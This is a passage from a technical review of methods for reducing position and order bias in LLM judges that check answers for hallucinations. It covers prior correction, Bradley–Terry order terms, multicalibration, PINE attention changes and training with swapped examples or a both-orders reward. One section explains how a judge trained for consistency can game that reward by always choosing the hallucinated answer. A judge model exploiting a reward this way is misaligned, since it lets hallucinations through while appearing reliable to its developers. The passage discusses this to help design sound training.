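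Reasoning before the score often reduced the benefit, because it concentrated the probability on one option. In the same GPT-4o test, the average spread of the distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Soumik's judges did better with reasoning, but Soumik used their written verdicts, which don't include the distribution.

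Taking the mean does not remove position bias, because if a judge gives too much probability to the last option in a list, the mean moves toward that option. Wang, Zhang and Choi still ran pairs in both orders and averaged the results.

The method also works for single answers scored on a scale, but adds little to a yes/no verdict. With two labels, the mean is the probability of one of them, and it crosses 0.5 exactly when the top choice changes. The probability is still useful for ranking answers by risk or choosing a stricter cutoff. Neither benchmark tests hallucination detection specifically.

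### Dividing out the judge's prior

Prior correction tries to remove the position bias. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) introduced PriDe, which estimates how much a model favours each option slot regardless of content. PriDe computes this estimate, called the prior, from a small sample of questions with the options rotated through the slots. It then divides the model's probabilities on all other questions by the prior.

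With two slots, the correction is

corrected odds = observed odds / prior odds.

Suppose a judge gives the answer in slot A a probability of 0.62, and its estimated prior for slot A is 0.70. The observed odds are 0.62/0.38 = 1.63, and the prior odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Dividing the observed odds by the prior odds gives corrected odds of 0.70, or a probability of 0.41. The verdict changes from slot A to slot B because the judge favoured slot A by less than it usually does.

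PriDe needs the judge's probabilities but no human labels. If the developer estimates the prior on 5% of 1,000 pairs, judging all the pairs takes 1,050 calls, compared with 2,000 for swapping every pair. The correction mostly changes uncertain answers. On MMLU questions, Llama-2-chat-70B's top probability averaged 0.50 on the answers PriDe changed and 0.81 across all answers.

For a yes/no hallucination check, the developer can run a sample of answers with the labels in both orders and estimate the judge's bias toward the first label. Some simpler versions estimate the bias from each label's average probability, which is risky when one label is correct more often than the other. If 80% of answers are sound, a well-calibrated judge will give "supported" an average probability of 0.80. Dividing each label's probability by its average and rescaling would remove that accurate information along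 with any bias. An answer with a 0.75 probability of being supported would drop to 0.43 and count as a hallucination.

Worked examples in the prompt can also create a prior toward one answer. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that answers yes or no. Weighting the examples toward "yes" made it answer "yes" much more often, while equally weighting them toward "no" changed little, apparently because the judge already leaned toward "yes". The paper identifies prior correction as the remedy for this cause. If "yes" means "supported", skipping the correction could let more hallucinations through.

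### When one prior is not enough

A single prior works only if the judge's position bias is about the same in every case. Suppose half the pairs contain short answers, where the judge has no position bias, and half contain long answers, where its prior for slot A is 0.84. The average prior, computed in log-odds, is again 0.70.

| Pair | Observed probability for slot A | After removing the pair's own lean | After dividing by the average prior |
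|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Long answers | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

The average prior gives the wrong result in both rows. It reverses a genuine preference on the short pair and leaves a biased verdict unchanged on the long pair. Judging each pair in both orders would have measured the position bias for each pair separately.

Ok and colleagues found a similar limit in their multiple-choice tests. The estimated prior reflected a real bias, because the answers that changed with the order tended toward the letters it favoured, and dividing by a prior with its letters scrambled made this bias worse. But prior correction removed almost none of the changes, while reversal removed about a third. Changes were most common on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, so even a small bias remaining after the correction could change the answer.

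Applying the prior correction first and then combining the two orders reduced both the number of changes and how much they favored particular letters. However, this takes as many calls as swapping every case, so it saves none. A hallucination judge's bias may also vary from case to case, because its sources differ in length and in where the relevant passage appears.

### Strategies that need no labels

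Hanna and Feng, in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested several other strategies that need neither labelled data nor probabilities. They gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. In one strategy, the model reasoned before choosing. In another, called two-stage prompting, it answered without seeing the options, and a language model then matched that answer to one of them.

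The table gives the MMLU results for three of the models. The flip rates cover all rotations of the options, and the last four columns show changes in percentage points from the plain prompt.

| Model | Plain: accuracy | flip rate | Reasoning: accuracy | flip rate | Two-stage: accuracy | flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | +7.3 | −7.2 | −0.3 | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | +1.0 | +2.5 | −5.8 | +0.5 |
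| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | +6.5 | −1.5 | +0.3 | −5.3 |

No strategy helped reliably. Reasoning made GPT-4.1 mini and Llama more accurate. It also made GPT-4.1 mini more stable, but did not detectably change Llama's flip rate. Two-stage prompting made GPT-4.1 mini more stable but not more accurate, and it made Qwen less accurate. Its benefits on MMLU did not carry over consistently to ARC-Challenge.

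Llama's results also show why one measure of order bias can mislead. With reasoning, its choice still changed on 53% of questions, even though the spread of its accuracy across answer positions fell from 5.6 points to 0.8. The spread fell because the changes no longer favoured particular positions.

Scoring each option alone removes the order, but it creates ties. Tie-breaking decided whether the answer was right on 21% of Llama's MMLU questions and 5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. In another version, the model answered without seeing the options, and software matched its wording to one of them. This made the flip rate zero by design but sharply reduced accuracy.

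These tests measured factual knowledge, but the models answered questions rather than checking someone else's answers. A hallucination judge could adapt two-stage prompting by writing a free-text assessment of one answer, then assigning a label in a second call. The order of the labels could then affect only the second call. It is not known whether the free-text step would make the verdict more accurate, and Qwen's results suggest it might make it less accurate.

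### An order term in a Bradley–Terry model

When the goal is to rank systems, a statistical model can estimate position bias from all the comparisons together. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a score and sets the log-odds that one beats another to the difference between their scores. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term for order. The log-odds that judge *k* prefers system *i* to system *j* are

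*s*ₖᵢ − *s*ₖⱼ + *a* × *b*ₖ,

where *s*ₖᵢ is judge *k*'s score for system *i*, *b*ₖ is that judge's lean toward the first position, and *a* is 1 if system *i* comes first and −1 if it comes second.

If two systems' scores differ by 0.6 and the judge's lean toward the first position is 0.5, the better system has a 0.75 probability of winning when shown first and 0.52 when shown second. Removing the order term gives 0.65. Averaging the two probabilities gives almost the same result, but with a lean of 2 the average would be only 0.56. The average is still above 0.5 for the better system but understates its margin, so Cai and colleagues build their rankings from the scores instead.

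The method doesn't need every pair in both orders, but it needs a suitable mix of comparisons. If a benchmark compares every system with one baseline and always shows the baseline second, no calculation can separate the judge's position bias from the baseline's weakness. But if system A always comes before B, B before C, and A before C, adding the log-odds for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third cancels the systems' scores and leaves only the bias, *b*. Cai and colleagues give a general test for whether a set of comparisons can isolate *b*.

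A statistical correction has to estimate position bias separately for each judge. In BayesJudge, Zhang and colleagues found that three judges' biases ranged from almost none to overwhelming. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates an average position effect of −0.165 on MT-Bench (favoring the second answer), with a standard deviation of 0.337 between judges. If the effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten judges favor the first answer instead. In that data, Claude-v1's answers appeared second far more often than first, and Llama-13B's the reverse, so the bias also affected the ranking of the systems.

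Leaving out the order term can also make a judge look worse than it is, because a strong preference for one position makes its verdicts seem only loosely related to quality. *OSCAR* (2026) uses a similar model with further terms for length and for answers from the judge's own model family. Without an order term, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges in sensitivity to differences in quality, but with one it ranked 15th. A developer who weighted judges by the sensitivity estimated without the term would give such a judge too little influence.

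### Adding a few human comparisons

Removing the bias leaves each judge's own preferences, which may differ from people's. DIAL's second stage therefore estimates the preferences that the judges share and the main ways they disagree. It assumes that human preferences are a mixture of these few patterns, and uses human comparisons to estimate that mixture.

Estimating a mixture of *d* patterns can require many fewer human labels than estimating every score from human data alone. With *N* systems and *n* human comparisons, estimating every score adds about (*N* − 1)/(2*n*) to the expected log loss, while estimating the mixture adds about *d*/(2*n*). For 20 systems, 200 human comparisons and three patterns, these increases are about 0.048 and 0.008.

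The benefit disappears if people value something that none of the judges' patterns captures. In this example, the patterns help only if the resulting mismatch adds less than 0.04 to the log loss. More human comparisons won't reduce the mismatch, so DIAL tests its predictions on held-out human comparisons and adjusts how much weight it puts on the judges. This matters for hallucinations because a false claim that every judge believes may not show up in their disagreements.

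Cai and colleagues tested DIAL in simulations and on three sets of human preferences, with more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. They report that it stayed accurate when one order was much more common than the other, and that it needed few human labels to produce rankings close to people's. The adaptive weighting helped most when the judges' data were sparse or misleading.

The targets were general preferences, so the results don't show how well DIAL would rank systems by faithfulness. The order term has the same weakness as a single prior, because it gives each judge one order bias for all pairs. DIAL also outputs scores only for systems, so a developer can't use it to check whether a particular answer contains a hallucination.

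The order term can also be used to model yes/no checks, where the log-odds of "unsupported" depend on the answer and on which label comes first. If the judge sees each answer only once, the statistical model can't separate these two effects for any single answer. Randomising the label order still makes it possible to estimate the average order effect, and judging a subset of answers in both orders would show how much that effect varies between answers.

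### Correcting across groups of cases

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses CaLLM, a method based on calibration that allows the correction to differ between kinds of cases. A judge is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives the first answer a 70% chance of being better, people prefer the first answer 70% of the time. A judge can be calibrated overall but still be overconfident when a certain system's answer comes first and underconfident when it comes second.

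CaLLM aims for multicalibration, which requires the judge's probabilities to be right within many overlapping groups at once. The developer needs answer pairs with human verdicts, the judge's probability for each pair, and a numerical representation of the question and answers. The method looks for patterns in that representation where the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, and adjusts them until the remaining errors are small.

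In the earlier example, suppose people preferred the first answer in only 42% of the long pairs that the judge gave 0.80. CaLLM could lower the probability for those pairs without changing it for the short pairs. It doesn't need the pairs to be labeled by length, as long as the representation reflects length.

The paper proves a limit on the bias that remains in any group. The limit is looser for rare groups and tighter for groups the developer names explicitly, for example by including which system's answer came first, because the method then doesn't have to infer the group from the text. On five sets of pairwise preferences, CaLLM reduced calibration errors for both named and unnamed groups and improved the judge's predictions.

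A well-calibrated group of verdicts can still include some that depend on order. If putting an answer first raises the judge's probability too much on half the pairs and lowers it too much on the other half, the errors cancel in the average. CaLLM can correct these errors only if something in its data distinguishes the two halves. The paper distinguishes its measure of bias from swap consistency, so a developer using CaLLM still needs a swap test.

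Multicalibration seems the best suited of these methods to a yes/no verdict on one answer, because it needs only a probability and a correct label for each case. The researchers tested it only on pairs of answers, and not on hallucination detection. A developer could define groups by label order, the position of the decisive passage and the length of the sources. As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, the labelled answers must match the answers the judge will check in practice, both in label order and in difficulty.

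The main obstacle is the number of labelled answers required. Two label orders, three places for the decisive passage and five bands of confidence make 30 combinations. A developer would need 1,500 labelled answers to have 50 for each combination, and the error rate in each would still be uncertain by up to 14 percentage points either way. CaLLM can share information between combinations, so it may need fewer, but a developer with only 200 labelled answers should correct for at most one or two named groups.

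## Changing the judge so that order matters less

Swapping, averaging and statistical correction leave the judge model unchanged. A developer who has the model's weights can also make it less sensitive to order, either by changing how it processes text or by training it.

### Where order enters a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. Most operations in a layer handle each token separately, so they give the same result wherever the token appears. The exception is attention, which combines information from different tokens. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2025), order affects attention in two ways.

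One source of position bias is the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If the notice that Aldery Bridge has closed comes before the notice that it has reopened, the model can use the closure notice when it processes the reopening notice, but not the other way around. Swapping the notices reverses this.

The other is position encoding. Attention gives each token a query vector and a key vector, and the weight of token *j* in the update of token *i* is proportional to

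exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the vectors. Most models first rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the weight depends partly on the distance between the two tokens. Moving a passage changes its distance from everything else.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask favours distant text and the rotation favours nearby text. That would help explain why models often use evidence at the start and end of a prompt better than evidence in the middle. Their test with Llama-3-8B and 20 documents mostly fits this idea, but they present it as a hypothesis.

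Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced the effect of order through three small models that read images and text. When they reordered the answer options, the models' internal predictions were identical up to the first attention step and differed right after it. They then made the positions, the attention mask or both depend on the content of the options instead of their order. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 75 questions, each in 24 orders.

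| Fixed when the options move | Same answer in all 24 orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| Positions | 20.0% | 28.7% |
| Mask | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Both | 96.0% | 32.4% |

Fixing only one of the two made the model less stable than fixing neither. Fixing both made nearly all the answers stable but lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, probably because the model's training data contained no text arranged this way.

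### PINE, step by step

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE (position-invariant inference), changes both the mask and the positions and needs no training. The developer marks the parts of the prompt that can change places, such as the two answers or the source passages. The method then works as follows:

1. Let the marked parts draw on each other in both directions. Within each part, tokens still draw only on earlier tokens, which preserves the order of the words.
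2. Calculate how important each part is to each other part, using the queries and keys before rotation. The importance of part B to part A is the sum of the attention weights from A's tokens to B's tokens, divided by the number of tokens in B. Without the division, longer parts would score higher, and in a pilot this turned position bias into length bias.
3. Assign new positions. When the model updates part A, A takes the last place and the other parts line up before it, with the most important one closest. The text itself doesn't move, only the position numbers used in the calculation.
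4. Do the same for every token after the marked parts, including the tokens of the verdict.
5. Repeat this in every layer and in every attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer).

For example, when the model updates the closure notice, the newspaper report on the repair may be more important than the reopening notice. The order of positions is then reopening notice, newspaper report, closure notice. The order may be different when the model updates the newspaper report. Neither order depends on how the developer arranged the passages.

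We can prove layer by layer that the verdict can't depend on that arrangement. Before the first layer, a token's numbers don't depend on where its passage is placed. If the numbers entering a layer are the same for every arrangement, then so are the importance scores, the new positions and the mask, and therefore the numbers leaving that layer. The final output is therefore the same for every arrangement.

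The guarantee covers moving a whole block, including any letter or number attached to it. If a developer keeps the labels "Answer A" and "Answer B" in place and swaps the texts under them, the blocks have new contents, and a preference for one letter can still affect the verdict. The method also ignores the order of the marked blocks, so a timeline should be marked as one block.

### PINE's results and cost

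Wang and colleagues tested PINE as a judge on the 23 datasets of RewardBench. The table gives accuracy for five of the models. "Random" is ordinary judging with the answers in random order. "Mean" is the average of two accuracies, one with the better answer always first and the other with it always second. The reasoning pairs are mathematical solutions and computer programs.

| Judge | All pairs: random | mean | PINE | Reasoning pairs: random | mean | PINE |
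|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 64.8 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 76.0 | 77.3 | 77.4 | 78.9 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 72.8 | 74.6 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 81.1 | 81.5 | 82.9 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.4 | 83.9 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 91.3 |

The paper reports that PINE beats random order by 8 to 10 points on reasoning pairs in most cases. But some of the random-order figures look too low, since accuracy in random order should fall about midway between the accuracies for the two fixed orders. Llama-3 8B scored 65.3% on reasoning pairs in random order, below its scores with the better answer always first (80.3%) and always second (66.0%). Compared with the mean of the two fixed orders, PINE's gain shrinks from 8.1 points to almost nothing for this model and from 8.7 points to about 3.5 for Llama-3 70B. Qwen1.5 72B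 did clearly worse with PINE.

Wang and colleagues also compared PINE with averaging over both orders, using Llama-3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B. PINE was 4.4 and 4.8 points more accurate on reasoning pairs, but only 0.8 and 0.2 points more accurate over all pairs.

PINE lowered accuracy for eight of nine models on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, which include LLMBar's superficially appealing wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found that the altered models followed instructions slightly less well and sometimes answered the user's question instead of comparing the two answers. PINE may also lower accuracy in hallucination checks, where a fluent false statement can be superficially appealing in the same way.

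The question-answering test is closer to the task of a judge that reads source passages. Llama-3 70B received 10 or 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. PINE was 1.2 points more accurate than the ordinary model's average with 10 documents and 2.0 points less accurate with 20. Wang and colleagues suspect that the importance scores become less reliable when there are many documents. PINE did avoid the ordinary model's worst case, in which the document containing the answer is in an unfavourable position.

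PINE took about twice as long as ordinary judging for two answers, which is about as long as running the judge in both orders, and about eight times as long for questions with 20 documents. The code was not optimised, so these times could fall. For 20 documents, averaging over four random orders would take about half as long as PINE and require no change to the model, though some order effect would remain.

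### Shared positions and distillation

Cheng and colleagues assign positions more simply. All the parts that can change places start at the same position number, and the text after them starts beyond the end of the longest part. In one version of the mask, the parts can't draw on each other, but the text after them can draw on all of them. In the other, the parts draw on each other in both directions. The two-way version worked better when the researchers swapped an image with the question about it, because the model needs to relate the two.

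To recover lost accuracy, they trained each altered model to imitate its original version, a technique called distillation. The original model answered about 1,600 multiple-choice questions with the options in one order, and the altered model learned to give each option the same probability as the original had. Training changed only small matrices added to the attention layers. The training loss used the original model's probabilities, not the correct answers, but the correct answers helped to select the questions and decide which version of the trained model to keep.

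The tests changed the order of answer options, images, worked examples, or the image and the question. The table shows results averaged over three models and eight test settings.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in every order | Same answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% | 53.3% | 73.2% |
| Shared positions | 63.3% | 62.5% | 97.4% |
| Shared positions and distillation | 66.2% | 65.6% | 98.2% |

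The share of questions answered correctly in every order rose in all 24 combinations of model and setting, which is convincing evidence of a gain in stability. Average accuracy also rose, but almost nine tenths of that gain came from one set of 153 questions that compare two books. In the other settings, average accuracy rose by only about 0.4 points.

Reordering answer options is the closest match to reordering a judge's list of labels. In that test, the share of questions that got the same answer in every order rose from 61–83% to 96–99%, while average accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +1.7 points. The method needs one call per question, whereas majority voting over all orders needed 2 to 24. Majority voting was 4.0 and 5.2 points less accurate than the method for two of the models and 0.5 points more accurate for the third.

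Order can still matter slightly because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On the 75 LLaVA questions, shared positions without distillation gave the same answer in every order 93.3% of the time with ordinary 16-bit numbers and 100% with 32-bit numbers. Rounding could also occasionally break PINE's guarantee, so a developer should still run a swap test after changing the model.

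All three models are small (roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters), and none acted as a judge. A hallucination judge may also need to compare passages that contradict each other, and it isn't clear whether blocking attention between passages would make that harder.

### Training on swapped copies

Developers can also change the judge's training data without changing the transformer's design. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained open-weight judges on GPT-4's scores for pairs of answers to general questions. To reduce position bias, they copied training examples and swapped the two answers in each copy, along with the scores and the answer numbers in GPT-4's explanation. If one answer is better, a judge that always favours the first will then be wrong on either the original or the copy.

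The table shows the effect on a judge with 7 billion parameters. The last two rows show the results when Zhu and colleagues used more examples without swapping.

| Training examples | Agreement with GPT-4 | Position consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| 3,500, with swapping | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| 10,000 | 78.9% | 78.3% |
| 100,000 | 83.7% | 82.6% |

Adding copies of the training examples with the answers swapped raised consistency by 5.4 points but agreement by only 0.6. Increasing the training set to 10,000 examples raised consistency almost as much and agreement by 3 points. Swapped copies can be made automatically from existing examples, so there is little reason not to use them, but they don't replace new examples.

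When Zhu and colleagues trained a judge without reference answers but supplied them during testing, its consistency was 67.8%, and it favoured the first answer on 29.4% of pairs. When they trained and tested it with references, its consistency was 81.2%. Developers training a hallucination judge should therefore include source passages in the training examples, in the format the judge will see in use.

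JudgeLM's position bias also appears in later tests. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, gave 11 text-writing judges 500 pairs with the better answer first, then moved it to second place. After the swap, 31.5% of JudgeLM-7B's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 9.1% for o4-mini and 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1. This measure detects a bias toward the first position but can miss a bias toward the second. It also includes some chance variation because the test had no repetition control.

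### Rewarding a correct verdict in both orders

In reinforcement learning, a judge writes its own reasoning and verdict, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. *J1* (2025) trains two judges this way, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A second reward is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders.

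A little arithmetic shows why this should reduce position bias. Suppose a judge is right with probability *p*₁ when the better answer comes first and *p*₂ when it comes second. If the two runs are independent, the average rewards are

basic reward: (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2,

both-orders reward: *p*₁ × *p*₂.

A judge that always picks the first answer gets 0.5 from the basic reward, the same as one that guesses at random. It gets nothing from the both-orders reward, while the random guesser gets 0.25. The both-orders reward also increases more when the judge improves on its weaker order. If *p*₁ is 0.9 and *p*₂ is 0.5, raising *p*₂ by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward, while raising *p*₁ by 0.1 adds only 0.05. Under the basic reward, either change adds 0.05.

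A judge with a very strong position bias will almost never receive the both-orders reward, so it will have few successes to learn from. Training could start with swapped copies or the basic reward and add the both-orders reward later.

### Training against many biases at once

Zhou and colleagues trained judges against 12 kinds of bias, including position, length and an authoritative tone. They started with 65,000 answer pairs. For style biases, they used GPT-4o to write additional wrong answers with a misleading feature, such as invented citations. For position bias, they changed the order of the answers. GPT-4o then checked that the right answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the generated examples.

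The judge first learned from 100 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning for each bias. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it wrote four judgements for each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A verdict scored 1 if it matched the label and 0 if it didn't, with 0.5 subtracted for a badly formatted reply. This reward scores each order separately, unlike the both-orders reward in *J1*.

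The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Correct verdicts lost" is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong when the researchers added a bias, combined over all 12 kinds of bias. The last two columns show results on general benchmarks, where a verdict counts only if it is right in both orders.

| Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on biased pairs | Correct verdicts lost | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
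|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% |
| Same method, no biased examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% |
| With biased examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% |

The biased examples roughly halved the share of correct verdicts lost, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the effect on position bias alone for the trained judges. The best available evidence on order comes from two general benchmarks, where the biased examples lowered the scores by 0.7 and 3.7 points. Scores on two other benchmarks, calculated the same way, also fell slightly. Most of the improvement on all four came from ordinary training.

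The trained judge was also 5.3 points more accurate on the biased pairs than on the original ones, which suggests overcorrection. In the training examples and most of the tests, the misleading feature appears in the worse answer. The judge may therefore have learned that an authoritative tone or extra length counts against an answer, instead of learning to ignore it. A developer can make the same mistake with order by always putting the hallucinated answer first in the added examples, since this would teach the judge to prefer the second position. The hallucinated answer should come first in half of the added examples and second in the other half.

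### Why consistency is a poor training target

A developer without labelled answers could reward a judge whenever its verdict stays the same after the answers are swapped. The table compares this reward with the both-orders reward for a pair with one faithful and one hallucinated answer.

| | Right with the faithful answer second | Wrong with the faithful answer second |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the faithful answer first** | consistency 1, both-orders 1 | consistency 0, both-orders 0 |
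| **Wrong with the faithful answer first** | consistency 0, both-orders 0 | consistency 1, both-orders 0 |

A judge that always chooses the hallucinated answer falls in the bottom right cell every time, so it gets the full consistency reward without ever being right. When a judge checks one answer at a time, the equivalent failure is to label everything "supported", which lets every hallucination through regardless of how the passages, labels or claims are ordered.

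Training for consistency can also make an uncertain judge worse. A judge with no position bias that picks the faithful answer with probability *p* is consistent with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², by the earlier swap-test formula. At *p* = 0.4 this is 0.52, and lowering *p* is the quickest way to increase it. The consistency reward would therefore push the judge toward choosing the hallucinated answer every time. The both-orders reward avoids this problem because it is *p*², which always increases with *p*.

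Cheng and colleagues' results include a case where consistency rose while accuracy fell. On a set of questions about faces, shared positions without distillation raised the proportion of LLaVA's answers that were the same in every order from 20.8% to 93.8%, but its average accuracy fell from 25.9% to 18.3%.

The both-orders reward needs correct labels, but a developer can create many of them for hallucinations by changing one detail in a faithful answer, as in the swap test. To train a judge that sees one answer, the developer could show it the same answer twice, with the passages and labels in different orders, and reward it only if both verdicts are correct. The training set should contain as many sound answers as hallucinated ones, because if 80% were sound, a judge that passed everything would earn 80% of the possible reward.

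### Access, cost and evidence

| Method | Access needed | Labelled data | Cost per verdict | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINE | weights and attention code | none | about 2 times the usual time for two answers, 8 times for 20 documents | answer pairs, questions with documents |
| Shared positions and distillation | weights and attention code | about 1,600 questions, plus 1,000 for validation | one call | questions about images |
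| Swapped training copies | weights or a fine-tuning service | thousands of judged pairs | one call | answer pairs |
| Both-orders reward | weights or a service that accepts custom rewards | pairs with a known better answer | one call, with reasoning | answer pairs |
| Training against many biases | weights or a service that accepts custom rewards | judged pairs and generated wrong answers | one call, with reasoning | answer pairs |

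None of the results above come from hallucination detection, and the three training methods reorder answers rather than evidence. PINE's test with retrieved documents is the closest to a judge that reads passages. PINE was slowest on that test, and with 20 documents it was less accurate than the ordinary model's average.

A developer who can reach the judge only through an ordinary API can't use any of these methods and has to run the judge in several orders or correct its output. A developer who has the weights can easily try PINE on pairs of answers because it needs no training, but it has to beat averaging over both orders, which takes about as much compute. Training makes more sense for a judge that will check a very large number of answers, because each verdict then takes one call instead of the two needed to run an untrained judge in both orders. The developer should first compare the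 trained judge with the untrained one run in both orders, using labelled hallucinations and putting the passages in orders that the trained judge didn't see in training.
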